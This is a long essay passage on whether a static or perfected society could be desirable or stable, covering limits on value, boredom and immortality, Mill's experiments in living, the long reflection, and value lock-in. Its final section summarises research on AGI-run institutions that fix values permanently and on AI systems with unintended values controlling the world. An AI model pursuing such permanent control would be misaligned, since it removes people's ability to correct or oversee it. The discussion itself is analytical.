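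Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, gave a more general argument for limits. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach after t years grows at most in proportion to t³. In their basic calculation this volume grows forever, but the growth rate is only 3/t per year, which is 0.3 per cent after 1,000 years and 0.003 per cent after 100,000. Over much longer periods, the expansion of the universe probably limits the total amount of matter anyone can reach.

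They also tried absurdly favourable assumptions, in which people instantly turned all the mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings into human beings, each producing 10^100 dollars' worth of value every year for 100,000 years. Even then, the return compared with the present value of everything humanity now produces would be only about 0.3 per cent a year.

Value might grow faster than matter if new arrangements were much better than old ones, but Sandberg and Manheim argued that value would still be finite. By their estimate, the Milky Way could store at most about 10^134 bits, and only a finite number of arrangements of matter are possible. If we can rank them all, at least one must be the best. This supports the first step of the argument for a static society, because it means there is a global optimum to reach. A society might still not find it, because it could examine only a tiny fraction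 of the arrangements.

Sandberg and Manheim conceded that current physics might be wrong, but they thought a loophole allowing infinite value was unlikely, partly because advances in physics have tended to reveal stricter limits on what can happen.

### Thinking in a cooling universe

A society that had stopped growing could keep thinking, but thinking uses energy. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time Without End* (1979) that a finite supply of energy could be enough for an infinite number of thoughts. As the universe cools, each thought can use less energy, provided the thinkers also cool down and think more slowly.

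Suppose that in the nth era a society's temperature is 1/n of what it was in the first. It thinks 1/n times as fast, and each thought uses 1/n times as much energy. The total number of thoughts is proportional to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which grows without limit. The total energy is proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.65. Dyson's full scheme also included long periods of hibernation, because very cold minds can't get rid of their waste heat fast enough to think all the time.

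Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that this couldn't go on for ever. One difficulty is that a hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which also uses energy and can break. A more basic difficulty is that the temperature of empty space stops falling at a certain point if the expansion of the universe is speeding up, as astronomers discovered in the late 1990s that it is.

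Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, put this final temperature at about 3 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero and expected the universe to reach it in about 1.4 trillion years. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is a constant of nature. If T has a minimum above absolute zero, so does the energy needed to erase a bit, and a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of erasures.

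A computer can avoid much of this energy use by working reversibly, so that its calculations erase nothing and could run backwards. But Sandberg and colleagues pointed out that it would still have to erase some information to correct errors and create fresh memory. Machines also decay, so a society couldn't save its energy for ever.

The final temperature is nevertheless so low that Sandberg and colleagues estimated a given amount of energy could then power up to 10^30 times as much computation as it could today. A civilisation that wanted to think as much as possible might therefore gather its resources and stay dormant for hundreds of billions of years. An observer would probably call it static, although it would be waiting in order to do more later.

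### Would everything eventually repeat?

A society with unlimited energy but limited memory would still have to repeat itself. A bit has two possible values, so a machine with n bits has 2^n possible states. If the machine is deterministic and nothing outside affects it, its current state determines the next one. Within 2^n steps it must return to an earlier state, and from there it will repeat the same cycle for ever.

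For a machine with three bits, this happens within eight steps. For one with 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters of text, it might take 2^300 steps, or about 2 × 10^90. At a billion steps per second, that would take roughly 6 × 10^73 years, compared with the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years.

Energy would probably run out first. If a society could convert the entire mass of the Earth into energy and use it at the final temperature of the universe, it could erase about 2 × 10^94 bits. A machine with 320 bits has about a hundred times that many states, so if it erased one bit at each step, it would run out of energy before it could visit them all. A society would have vastly more than 320 bits. (Some machines repeat much sooner, of course, if their rules lead them into a short cycle.)

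Avoiding exact repetition is also very easy. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible states, so a society that could add one bit whenever it had used up its existing states would never have to repeat one. It could do this just by keeping a calendar. If every day had a higher number than the last, no two days would be exactly alike, even if people spent them all the same way.

For this reason, the number of possible states is a poor guide to how much worthwhile novelty there is. There are about 10^1,477 possible texts of 1,000 characters in a 30-character alphabet, and almost all are gibberish. If one in 10^1,000 were worth reading, there would be 10^477 good ones, far more than anyone could ever read. If one in 10^1,470 were, there would be only about 10 million, and a large society could read them all in a day. The good ones might also include many near-copies that differ by a word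 or two.

Exact repetition might not bother anyone who went through it, either. If the whole society returned to an earlier state, its memories and records would revert too, so nobody could remember the previous cycle. Every discovery would feel as new as it did the first time. Anyone who thinks such a society has lost something must believe that repetition is bad even when nobody could ever notice it.

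A society could also run out of new things to find long before any of its members did. In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson predicted that our distant descendants would spread across space and redesign their minds and bodies into a vast range of creatures. Nearly fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he still expected them to live in a much more fragmented world, with much slower growth and innovation than today. A historian of that civilisation might find nothing new to record for a million years. But the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a traveller could spend a very long life visiting strange societies and see only a few of them.

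## Would people in a stable paradise be bored?

People could enjoy every day of a million years in which their civilisation discovered nothing, and they could all be bored even if it kept making discoveries. Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of boredom as a problem for immortality.

### A character that runs out

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that an endless life would become unbearable. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, is the daughter of a sixteenth-century court physician who tested an elixir of life on her. By Williams's count she has been 42 for 300 years, and nothing interests her any more. She says that singing and silence are the same in the end, refuses another dose of the elixir, and dies.

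Williams explained her condition by distinguishing conditional desires from categorical ones. People usually have conditional desires, such as wanting food or painkillers, on the assumption that they will go on living, and someone could want both while hoping to die soon. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a novel or see one's children grow up, can itself be a reason to stay alive.

For an endless life to be worth wanting, Williams thought, the person living it would have to be me, and the life would have to appeal to me given what I care about now. He argued that it could not meet both conditions for ever:

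- If my character stays the same, only certain things can matter to me. With unlimited time I will have done them all, and I will have no categorical desires left.
- If my character changes enough to give me new ones, it is unclear that the later person is me, or why I should look forward to that person's life.

On this account, boredom comes from a limit in the person, so a changing world would not prevent it. Even if a society invented a new art form every century, someone like Elina would eventually get everything she could out of new art forms. If Williams was right, his argument counts against living for ever in any paradise, static or not.

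His worry about changing characters is hardest to assess when the changes are gradual. Suppose a woman loses 1 per cent of her interests each year and acquires as many new ones. She is almost the same from one year to the next, but after 69 years she has kept only half of her original interests, and after 1,000 years about one in 23,000. She survives if survival requires only that each stage closely resembles the one before, but not if it requires her to keep caring about some of the same things. Most people accept that they were once five years old, although they no longer want what they wanted then, which suggests that survival doesn't require much overlap.

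### Pleasures that can be repeated

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in 1994 by distinguishing pleasures that use themselves up from pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove they can may not want to climb it again. But people keep enjoying food, music and sex if they space them out. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) quotes the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved water after drinking it for 62 years.

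They imagine an endless, comfortable life with good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month. They agree that it lacks much of what people value, including love and achievement. Fischer claims only that someone living it would have a reason to prefer it to death. That answers Williams, but a paradise should presumably offer more.

If Fischer is right, a static paradise is also easier to accept, because a repeating cycle of such pleasures could keep its inhabitants from getting bored.

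Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin add that people would not run out of projects, such as curing diseases or writing novels. People keep writing new books, but they think their opponents imagine an immortal working through a library with a fixed number of them. Shelly Kagan, for example, predicted that after seeing billions of great works of art we would have got what there is to get out of them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that a work of art gives us an experience as well as information, and the experience may stay valuable after we have learned all we can. They say the same about friendship, since it would be odd to say that one has had many friends and got what there is to get out of them.

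1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes a similar case, a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and might never finish. But such examples are weaker in a solved world. New viruses might keep evolving for ever, as Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suggest, but machines would deal with them before human doctors began studying them, and the scientist could look up the answers. This objection applies much less to friendship and art, because nobody can enjoy them for someone else.

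According to the podcast Mortality Matters, Ben Bradley and Kris McDaniel argued that no single kind of desire can play every role that Williams's argument gives to categorical desires. The podcast also suggests that Fischer overestimates how many projects would stay unfinished if people had unlimited time, but it is more favourable to his idea that repetition can't use up what is valuable in itself.

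Connie Rosati, whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote, objected that people differ. Some find almost everything interesting, and others are happy with very little. So Williams may have been right about Elina but wrong about other people. This seems the most plausible view, since he doesn't show that everyone's character has a limit they would mind reaching.

Forgetting would also help prevent boredom. In *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), a short piece on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, two people look at ornamental carp and wonder if they get bored. One has heard that the fish remember only the last thirty seconds, so each lap of the pool is a surprise. Someone with a bad memory could even experience a first meeting more than once. Forgetting everything would bring back Williams's doubt about whether the same person survives, but ordinary forgetting might be enough. A reader who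 finishes a book every week, and can enjoy each one afresh after 50 years, would never need more than 2,600 books.

### Always having time

Boredom can also affect people who still care about things. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call this motivation-boredom, in which someone has projects but can't summon the energy to pursue them. They find this worry about immortality in Todd May, who wrote that immortals would always have time to try something later, and in Martha Nussbaum, who thought that people love and work so intensely partly because they know their opportunities are limited.

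They reply that people who never age can still die in accidents. They quote a calculation by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that people immune to ageing and disease would live for 5,775 years on average. If the risk were the same every year, about 18 per cent of them would reach 10,000, and the chance of reaching a million would be about 1 in 10^75. Such people would have plenty of time, but they couldn't put things off for ever.

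This reply works for Elina, who could have died falling off a horse. It works less well for a paradise, which would presumably prevent fatal accidents. But people who live for ever would still face some deadlines. A friend's wedding happens once, and someone who wants to be the first to prove a theorem has to hurry.

### What boredom is for

Psychologists can study boredom over an hour but not over a thousand years. Geana (2015), in *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration*, tested whether people get bored when a task stops teaching them anything useful. Her participants predicted numbers between 0 and 100 and earned more points for closer predictions. They played 24 games of 30 rounds each, and every few rounds they moved a slider to report how bored they were.

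The games came in three versions. In one, the numbers clustered around a hidden average, so people could improve by learning it. In another, every number was equally likely, so they couldn't improve. In the third, the screen showed each number before people "predicted" it, so they could score perfectly without learning anything.

The average boredom rating was 41 for the learnable games, 63 for the random ones and 80 for those with the answers on screen, where people could score best. Boredom in the random games started close to the level in the learnable ones, then rose as people realised that there was no pattern. People lost interest in noise, unlike the curious machines that kept watching random television channels. Games in which predictions improved more got lower boredom ratings, so boredom behaved more like the reverse of Schmidhuber's learning progress.

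In a second experiment, participants could press a button to leave a game and start another. They stayed longest in the learnable games, although they would have earned more by staying whenever the answers were on screen. Leaving those games cost them only a dollar or two. But Geana reports that in a pilot study, people offered as much as $40, about three times the usual payment, still quit a monotonous task much earlier than would make sense if they wanted only money.

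Boredom also depended on what else people could be doing. Geana had 40 Princeton undergraduates play a two-armed bandit game for about 20 minutes, after telling them what they would do next. Those who expected to watch an entertaining video found the game more boring than those who expected to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. Players who were more bored explored more, but only in games that left them enough choices to use what they learned. A paradise might therefore make boredom worse, because there would always be something better to do.

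*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, a paper by Geana and colleagues, proposes that boredom is a signal that helps people balance exploration and exploitation. Geana's thesis includes a computer model of how this could work. In the model, an agent moves between tasks and improves at each one the longer it stays. The tasks are similar, so the agent can learn what to expect from the next one by trying several. An agent that left when a task stopped being informative learned about the whole set sooner than one that always stayed to the end. With some settings, it also earned more.

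In the model, the agent should stay longer in each task as it learns more about the whole set, and Geana notes that leaving early helps mainly while there is still a lot to learn. If the tasks can change, the restless agent also notices the changes sooner. So boredom is useful to people who don't yet know their options or whose options keep changing, but people who knew all their options in an unchanging world would no longer need it.

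These experiments used short computer games, so they can't show how anyone would feel after centuries of music and friendship. They also don't contradict Fischer, because a glass of water can satisfy people each time they get thirsty, even though it teaches them nothing new.

### Editing boredom out

If boredom were no longer useful, a society with enough control over the brain could remove it. *Utopic Nightmares* suggests doing this once technological progress no longer makes up for living with less than perfect pleasure. Its author was happy to wait until people understood all the consequences.

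*Against Against Boredom* replies with a deliberately simple model of an agent. Let V(t) measure how well the agent is doing at time t, which the essay equates with how many future situations it can still reach. The agent's feelings depend on whether V is rising or falling, plus a constant c:

R(t) = V(t) − V(t − 1) + c

Suppose V rises from 100 to 110 and then to 115, where it stays. If c is −2, the agent's feelings are 8, 3, −2, −2 and so on, so it is unhappy for ever once V stops rising. If c is 2, its feelings are 12, 7, 2, 2 and so on, so it is happy for ever, even though V is the same. The essay argues that humans have a negative c, and that raising it would make a standstill feel better without improving the agent's situation.

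The essay's comparison of boredom with simulated annealing works only if a negative c pushes the agent off a local optimum, and in the formula it doesn't. Suppose the agent at 115 could move to a neighbouring state worth 113. With c at −2, staying feels like −2 and moving feels like −4. With c at 2, staying feels like 2 and moving feels like 0. Staying feels better either way, because c applies to both choices. To move the agent, boredom would have to penalise staying in particular, or make the agent's choices more random. Geana found some support for the second possibility, since her more bored participants chose more randomly in the longer games.

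This flaw in the model is useful to those who want to make life more pleasant, because if c doesn't affect choices, a society could raise it without changing anyone's preference for improvement. The British philosopher David Pearce has proposed something similar for suffering in general. He would redesign minds so that their worst moments were still pleasant, while better and worse experiences continued to guide them. A stale activity would then feel less wonderful than a fresh one, so people would still have a reason to switch.

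*Against Against Boredom* also objects that people content with standing still would stop growing. The *Utopic Nightmares* author agreed that this would be a loss, but replied that improvements might eventually become too small to be worth the pleasure people gave up for them.

Suppose boredom makes each year worse by 2, and the discoveries it prompts in year n make every later year better by 1/n. A society that always expects to last another 1,000 years should put up with boredom until about year 500, when a year's discoveries add a total of 2 over the next 1,000 years. For a society that always expects another million years, that point comes around year 500,000. The defender's reply is reasonable, but a long-lived society should give up "tiny" improvements only if they are extremely small. A few volunteers could also stay prone to boredom and make discoveries for everyone else.

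One reader objected that leaving the optimising to machines, as the author suggested, would make humans like pets, and that such a world shouldn't count as a utopia. Another thought society didn't need to edit out boredom, because it can prevent boredom by providing interesting things to do, just as it can prevent pain without removing the ability to feel it.

### Feeling bored and being boring

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom treats boredom as a feeling and interestingness as an objective feature of a life or an activity. Someone might be fascinated by counting blades of grass, and their life could still be objectively boring. Bostrom expects human nature to become "entirely malleable" at technological maturity, so boredom would be easy to cure. Whether people's lives would be interesting is a harder question, and Bostrom considers whether very long lives and enormous populations would use up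 the opportunities for interestingness.

The blogger Scott Alexander quotes some of Bostrom's answers in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*. Bostrom allows that a person might run out of interest in Shakespeare after a few decades of study. But he doubts that people would stop enjoying tea, and thinks the 162,330th cup might be as good as one drunk a century earlier. His point is close to Fischer's, that a life can still be good in some ways after it has stopped being interesting.

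He also points out that if interest depends on how much each experience adds to what we already know, most of us have already lived through the most interesting part of our lives. No lecture can add as much, proportionally, to an adult's knowledge as a toy xylophone did when they were one. Adults make up for this by thinking about more sophisticated things. If this slowdown were enough to ruin a life, it would already have ruined most adult lives.

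Bostrom suggests that a society that can't develop any further could be like "a living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing according to fixed rules. This is endless variation of one kind, so it wouldn't satisfy people who want entirely new kinds of experience.

According to Alexander, Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would exhaust all possible art. If they did, he suggests, they could adjust their standards of interest to notice finer and finer differences. This could be a real gain, as when a wine taster learns to detect flavours that were always there, or it could just lower the standard until everything counts as interesting. To tell which, we would need a criterion for which differences are worth noticing, and Bostrom's image of the kaleidoscope doesn't provide one.

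Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* notes that Bostrom considers making the universe more interesting as one aim for people in utopia, but criticises him for discussing only humans. It argues that anyone who lived to see such a world would change. Such changes would make boredom much easier to avoid, but they would also raise again Williams's question of whether the people who avoided it would still be us.

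### Can games stay interesting when everything is known?

Bostrom hopes that sport could keep people interested, but Alexander doubts it. If scientists understood genes and training so well that a computer could predict exactly how much every weightlifter could lift next year, the result of a contest would depend on who missed a training session. Team games would stay interesting for longer, because a gust of wind could still change the result. Geana's experiment supports Alexander's worry, since her participants were most bored when they could see the answers in advance.

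People could bring back uncertainty by giving up some knowledge or power. Alexander likes Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse on Everest really dies. He asks what should happen if the dying climber changes their mind and begs for rescue. He also imagines people spending a century as Napoleon, with little or no memory of their real lives, and then returning to bliss. They might prefer moving between levels of comfort to staying at one.

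The rules of these zones, like the rules of golf, never need to change. But to have the zones, a society with unlimited abilities must agree not to use some of them, and Alexander notes that this would give people something to argue about.

Alexander also wasn't sure he could write a story about people in a deep utopia whose lives looked happy and meaningful from outside, and he considered this a fair test of Bostrom's vision. But a life may not need trouble the way a story does. Most people would choose a contented marriage over the one in *Anna Karenina*, even though the contented one would make a dull novel.

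Other writers ask what would replace the activities that now hold people's interest. Robin Hanson's post *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, which collects reviews of the book, includes a complaint that Bostrom surveys every possible account of what keeps life interesting without predicting which is right. Agatonović (2025) notes that people have traditionally realised themselves through work, which might disappear in a world run by machines.

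*A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom* goes further and claims that when suffering is removed, boredom takes its place. It concludes that we should preserve the conditions for striving as well as relieve pain. Striving may well matter, but it doesn't require suffering. The game that bored Geana's participants least involved no suffering and gave them all something to learn.

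### Is boredom evidence that something is wrong?

Boredom is evidence against a way of life only if people are more likely to feel it when something better exists. This is probably true at present, because someone bored with a job or a town often has better options they haven't tried. A bored society that had explored very little should therefore take the feeling seriously.

People with brains like ours might get bored even in a society that had already found the best way to live, where they would have little left to learn about how to live. Their boredom would prompt them to look for something better when nothing better existed. They would have good reason to adjust it if they could be sure they had found the best way to live. But people in a society stuck at a local optimum could feel equally sure. This is a reason to make restlessness pleasant, as Pearce's approach would, and to be slower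 about removing it.

Some people would object to a static life even if nobody in it were ever bored, because they value discovery itself, as Yudkowsky does. They would refuse a drug that made one perfect day enjoyable for ever. A defender of stasis could reply that they refuse only because evolution made them restless. But evolution also gave us our love for our friends, and few people would take a drug that made them equally happy alone. Technology could remove the feeling of boredom, but something would still be missing if discovery is part of a good life, and nobody could find out whether it is by checking how content the inhabitants were.

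## Should a society ever fix its values, and could it?

The ideal learners in bandit problems always know what counts as a reward, but a society could be unsure or confidently mistaken about this.

### Getting better at the wrong thing

Suppose a society believes that only happiness matters, and has to choose between a solitary way of life that scores 9 for happiness and a communal one that scores 8. Suppose also that friendship in fact matters as much as happiness, and that the solitary life scores 2 for friendship while the communal one scores 8. The society will choose the solitary life. A larger trial would show even more precisely that solitary people are happier. It could help the society find out how to produce happiness, but it couldn't show that other things are worth producing too, because nobody is recording them.

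Greater power can make it worse to fix the wrong values. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) compares three accounts of what makes a life go well: good experiences, getting what one wants, or a list of goods that includes knowledge and friendship. Today these accounts mostly agree in practice, because health, money and education help on all three. A civilisation that could design minds would have to choose between them. It might fill the world with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. If knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, this would lose nearly everything of value. But if only experience matters, a civilisation of scholars and friends would waste resources that could have supported far more bliss.

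Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people in past societies, sometimes even the victims, often failed to see that slavery or the subjugation of women was wrong. Future people might go further and engineer their own preferences, or their children's, so that mediocre circumstances satisfied them completely.

A society can still find such errors in other ways. Someone may notice that it treats two similar cases differently for no good reason, or try an unfamiliar way of life and find something the official scores leave out. These methods are much less reliable than measuring happiness, and they work only if some people are free to question the objective that everyone else is pursuing.

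### Mill's case for experiments in living

The classic argument for letting people experiment with how they live comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought people should be free to act on their opinions as well as hold them, at their own risk and as long as they didn't injure others. He argued that people make mistakes and that most of their truths are half-truths, so society should let them try different ways of life and see how each turns out in practice. He admitted that few of these experiments would improve on what people already do, but thought that without those few, life would become "a stagnant pool".

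Mill said this diversity is useful while people are imperfect, and until they become much better at seeing all sides of the truth. A perfected society might therefore think this argument no longer applied to it, but Mill also had arguments that don't depend on ignorance.

One argument is that people differ. Mill observed that a man can't get shoes to fit him unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that a life is harder to fit. Like the argument that people want friends unlike themselves, this supports variety but not change over time.

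Another argument against fixing values is that choosing is part of living well. People who follow a custom merely because it is the custom don't exercise their judgement, even if the custom is excellent. Mill imagined automatons that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and thought replacing real people with them would be a loss. On this view, each new generation should work out for itself how to live, even if it always reaches the same answer. That would give every young person a period of exploration while the society as a whole stayed much the same.

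Mill also considered a society with nothing new left to do. He thought it would still need original minds, because without them people would forget why they did the old things and do them "like cattle". He argued that good beliefs and practices tend to become mechanical, and that a civilisation in that state can't withstand a shock. A perfected society could record its reasons, but records only help if people understand them. It might have to let some members reopen settled questions so that people continue to understand the answers.

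Mill's historical example is weak, because China invented printing and gunpowder during the thousands of years when he claimed it was "stationary". He thought China had stopped improving because it taught everyone the same maxims, whereas Europe had kept improving because its nations and classes followed many different paths. He was more perceptive about the England of his day, where he feared a conformity that allowed change "provided all change together". Clothing fashions might change twice a year while everyone still dressed alike. Such a society visibly changes from year to year, but it has no one whose different way of life might show the others what they are missing.

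Experiments in living are a limited test of values because they can change the people who judge them. A person who spends 20 years in a silent monastery may come to love silence because it is good, or because 20 years of it have changed what they love. Their report is still useful, but an outsider can't simply treat it as an ordinary data point.

### How small is the target?

A society has more reason to keep questioning its values if it could be pleasant and still fall far short of what was possible, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think could easily happen. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach, and a "eutopia" if it has at least 90 per cent. They define these values by comparing gambles, with extinction set at zero. For example, a eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a 50-50 gamble between eutopia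 and extinction is better than a guarantee of that other future.

"No Easy Eutopia" uses a "common-sense utopia" as its test case. In this society, a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and can do almost anything that harms nobody. Science advances, bargaining has replaced war, and animals hardly suffer. But the inhabitants might still treat conscious digital beings badly, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or keep their population far smaller than would be ideal. Each of these could be a serious loss, and they might never notice.

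Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be like a product of several factors, so a low score on any one makes the total low. In their simplest model, each factor is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores only about 0.03, while a future that just makes the top 0.1 per cent scores about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures score at least half that. A society that scored 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth would get 0.07, although its factors average 0.74.

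This result comes mostly from multiplying the five factors. If the value of a future were their average instead, the top one-thousandth of futures would start at about 0.87, and about 69 per cent of futures would be at least half that good. Which method is better depends on whether one good can make up for the lack of another. Freedom and friendship can't make up for a life of agony, which favours multiplying. But a happy, free and friendly society with no great music surely hasn't lost nearly all its value, which favours something closer to an average.

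Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue from scale. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible. A ceiling on how much good can count might avoid this. But if one happy star system is enough to get more than halfway to the ceiling, and good and bad count separately and equally, then one star system's worth of misery, scattered over billions of galaxies, would cancel more than half of the greatest possible good. They find that only a narrow range of views makes a mostly great future easy to reach, and that these views have serious problems.

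Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that their measure uncomfortably implies that people should prefer a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many truly wonderful futures. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt the measure, and so to doubt that the target is narrow. Moorhouse and MacAskill also say that a narrow target need not be unlikely, because people might aim for it and hit it.

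If the target is narrow, a society that fixes its values too early will probably miss it. But a society that had already hit it would have a strong reason to keep its values, because almost any change in them would make things worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill list both dangers. The first generation able to lock in its values might do so without ever having examined them, or values might keep changing until they were worthless.

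### Keeping good futures within reach

William MacAskill has proposed a way to aim for a near-best future without knowing what it looks like. A society would first aim for what he calls viatopia, a state in which it is on track for such a future. Similarly, teenagers who don't know what they want to do can still get a good education, and lost travellers can climb to higher ground to see where they are. MacAskill contrasts this approach with planning an ideal end state and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, as Karl Popper recommended.

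A viatopia would have things useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, ways of avoiding war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also help people reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and keep many futures possible. MacAskill adds that it should be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements, so a viatopia would fix some of its institutions to keep its choice of future open.

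One reader suggested that well-regulated markets could do this job, since they let a future emerge without anyone designing it. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that efficient markets don't necessarily produce good outcomes. Economists call an outcome efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing, and a world in which one person flourished and eight billion were miserable could meet that definition. The reader agreed that the plan would have to include redistribution.

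Ord calls his version of the idea the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), he divided humanity's path into three stages. People would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level and keep it there, then take their time to work out what they really want, and only then try to achieve their full potential. He argued that they should be reasonably confident about their aims before making bold and irreversible choices, such as redesigning human biology. He suggested that the reflection might last for centuries or more, and MacAskill has mentioned a million years.

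Robin Hanson thinks that trying to prevent irreversible change for centuries is a spectacularly bad idea. His main objection is that such change is ordinary. Millions of people make small choices about work, family and technology, these tend to go in the same direction, and within a few decades the results are too hard to undo. To prevent this, an authority would have to control far more than nuclear weapons and pandemics, which would make it a very intrusive world government.

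He also thinks that the reflection might never end. People would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to regard it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going. For example, 1,000 groups might vote independently once a year, each with a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to end it. With a veto for every group, they would all agree only about once in 23,000 years. If a simple majority were enough, the reflection would almost certainly end at the first vote.

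Hanson's objection is strongest against a plan to stop all irreversible change. Ord's aim is narrower. He is mainly concerned with bold choices that could settle the whole future, and he expected security from catastrophe to need only a bare minimum of binding international rules. For example, a society could forbid anyone to launch self-copying machines into space while letting fashions, cities and family life develop freely. But this would only partly answer Hanson, because those developments would change people's values during the reflection without anyone choosing the changes.

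### Does reflection postpone stasis or avoid it?

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a society's values are badly wrong, and each century of debate halves that chance. Fixing the wrong values would lose everything, while each century's delay costs one-billionth of what the future could be worth. The nth century of debate is worthwhile as long as

0.4/2ⁿ > 1/1,000,000,000

which is true for 28 centuries. The society should then act. If acting means fixing its values for good, the long reflection has postponed stasis by less than 3,000 years, even though delay was extremely cheap.

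The calculation assumes that debate keeps making progress. If the chance of error stopped falling at 5 per cent, more debate would be useless and the society might as well act sooner, accepting a 1 in 20 chance of being permanently wrong. If new kinds of doubt kept appearing as fast as people settled the old ones, the society would never know how close it was to the truth.

A society can act on its values without fixing them. It could build cities and settle planets according to its best guess, and leave its descendants able to change course. This would avoid a permanent decision if most of what it built could later serve other purposes. The drawback is that its descendants might change course for the worse. People who are 99.9 per cent sure of their values might reasonably worry more about foolish successors than about their own errors.

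During the reflection, a society would already be static in some respects, because it would hold its major institutions and physical expansion steady while its understanding of values grew.

### Dynamism and the case for stability

The American writer Virginia Postrel supplied political terms for this dispute in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). She defines dynamism as "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition" (quoted in Toner 2025, *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*). Its opposite, stasis, is a regulated world that values stability and control. Stasis describes how a society is governed more than whether it changes, since a central planner could order a new technology every year.

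Toner applies the contrast to disputes about AI. She thinks some proposals for making AI safe lean towards stasis, such as licensing the developers of the most powerful systems or preferring that only one project build them. But she thinks AI could also destroy dynamism, if it let a few people take permanent control or left humans with no say in what happened. She wouldn't call an economy of machines inventing things for one another dynamic, however busy it was, because her idea of dynamism includes people's ability to act.

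Postrel wants a dynamic society to have rules. By Toner's account, good rules for such a society let people act on their own knowledge and combine simple units in many ways. They protect criticism and competition, allow people to make lasting commitments, and leave room for groups to set up rival systems of more detailed rules. These rules work best if they rarely change, so a dynamic society may depend on a static framework. People won't spend decades on a new venture, for example, if contract law might disappear.

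There is also a moral reason to keep some things fixed. A learner in a bandit problem only loses some reward when it tries a bad option, but when a society tries one, particular people spend part of their lives worse off. Nobody should raise children without affection to find out whether affection matters. Mill's condition that experimenters act at their own risk rules out this experiment, and it makes many others harder to justify, because almost every new way of life eventually includes children who didn't volunteer.

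Some experiments could also destroy the society that runs them, ending all further exploration. If this risk is 1 in 1,000 each year, the society has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. If it instead halves the annual risk every century, its chance of surviving for ever is about 82 per cent. So a society that wants to explore for ever has to keep making exploration safer, which probably means never repealing certain prohibitions.

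A rule against fixing values may itself need to be permanent. Otherwise, a society could keep its values open to change for a million years, and then one determined group could fix them for good. The more this openness matters, the stronger the reason to prevent a vote from ending it.

### How lock-in could last

No society has kept its values unchanged for even a few thousand years, so permanent stasis may seem impossible. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his discussion of it hand-wavy and said no in-depth technical report supported it.

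In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions built on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that this is feasible, not that it will happen. They use AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

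An institution of this kind would have to preserve its values exactly. Written constitutions leave too much out, since nobody can ask their drafters about a technology they never imagined. An AI mind that understood the founders' intentions could answer such questions, and the institution could store it digitally without loss. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of corruption in a given period, independently of the others, and the institution restores all the copies from the majority version at the end. The majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000 with three copies, and about once in 80 million with nine. Storing the copies in different places would protect against earthquakes and other disasters that can destroy everything in one building.

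The institution would also need officials who stayed loyal. Human officials die and have ambitions of their own, but AI officials could live indefinitely, and the institution could test them in simulations before giving them power. This assumes that people learn how to give AI systems the values they intend. Finnveden and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this. They expect that if people never learn, AI systems with unintended values will control the world, and that this control might be just as permanent.

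Experience could still change an AI's values, as it changes people's. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy with the original values, tell it only what it needed to know, and let it decide. The institution could also ask many copies with different backgrounds the same question and take a majority vote. An extremely cautious institution could end philosophy by forbidding any line of thought that might change its values.

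Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up. It could then watch for anyone building a rival force or trying to leave for uninhabited parts of space. The researchers think only a few things could stop it from outside, such as alien civilisations or usable energy eventually running out.

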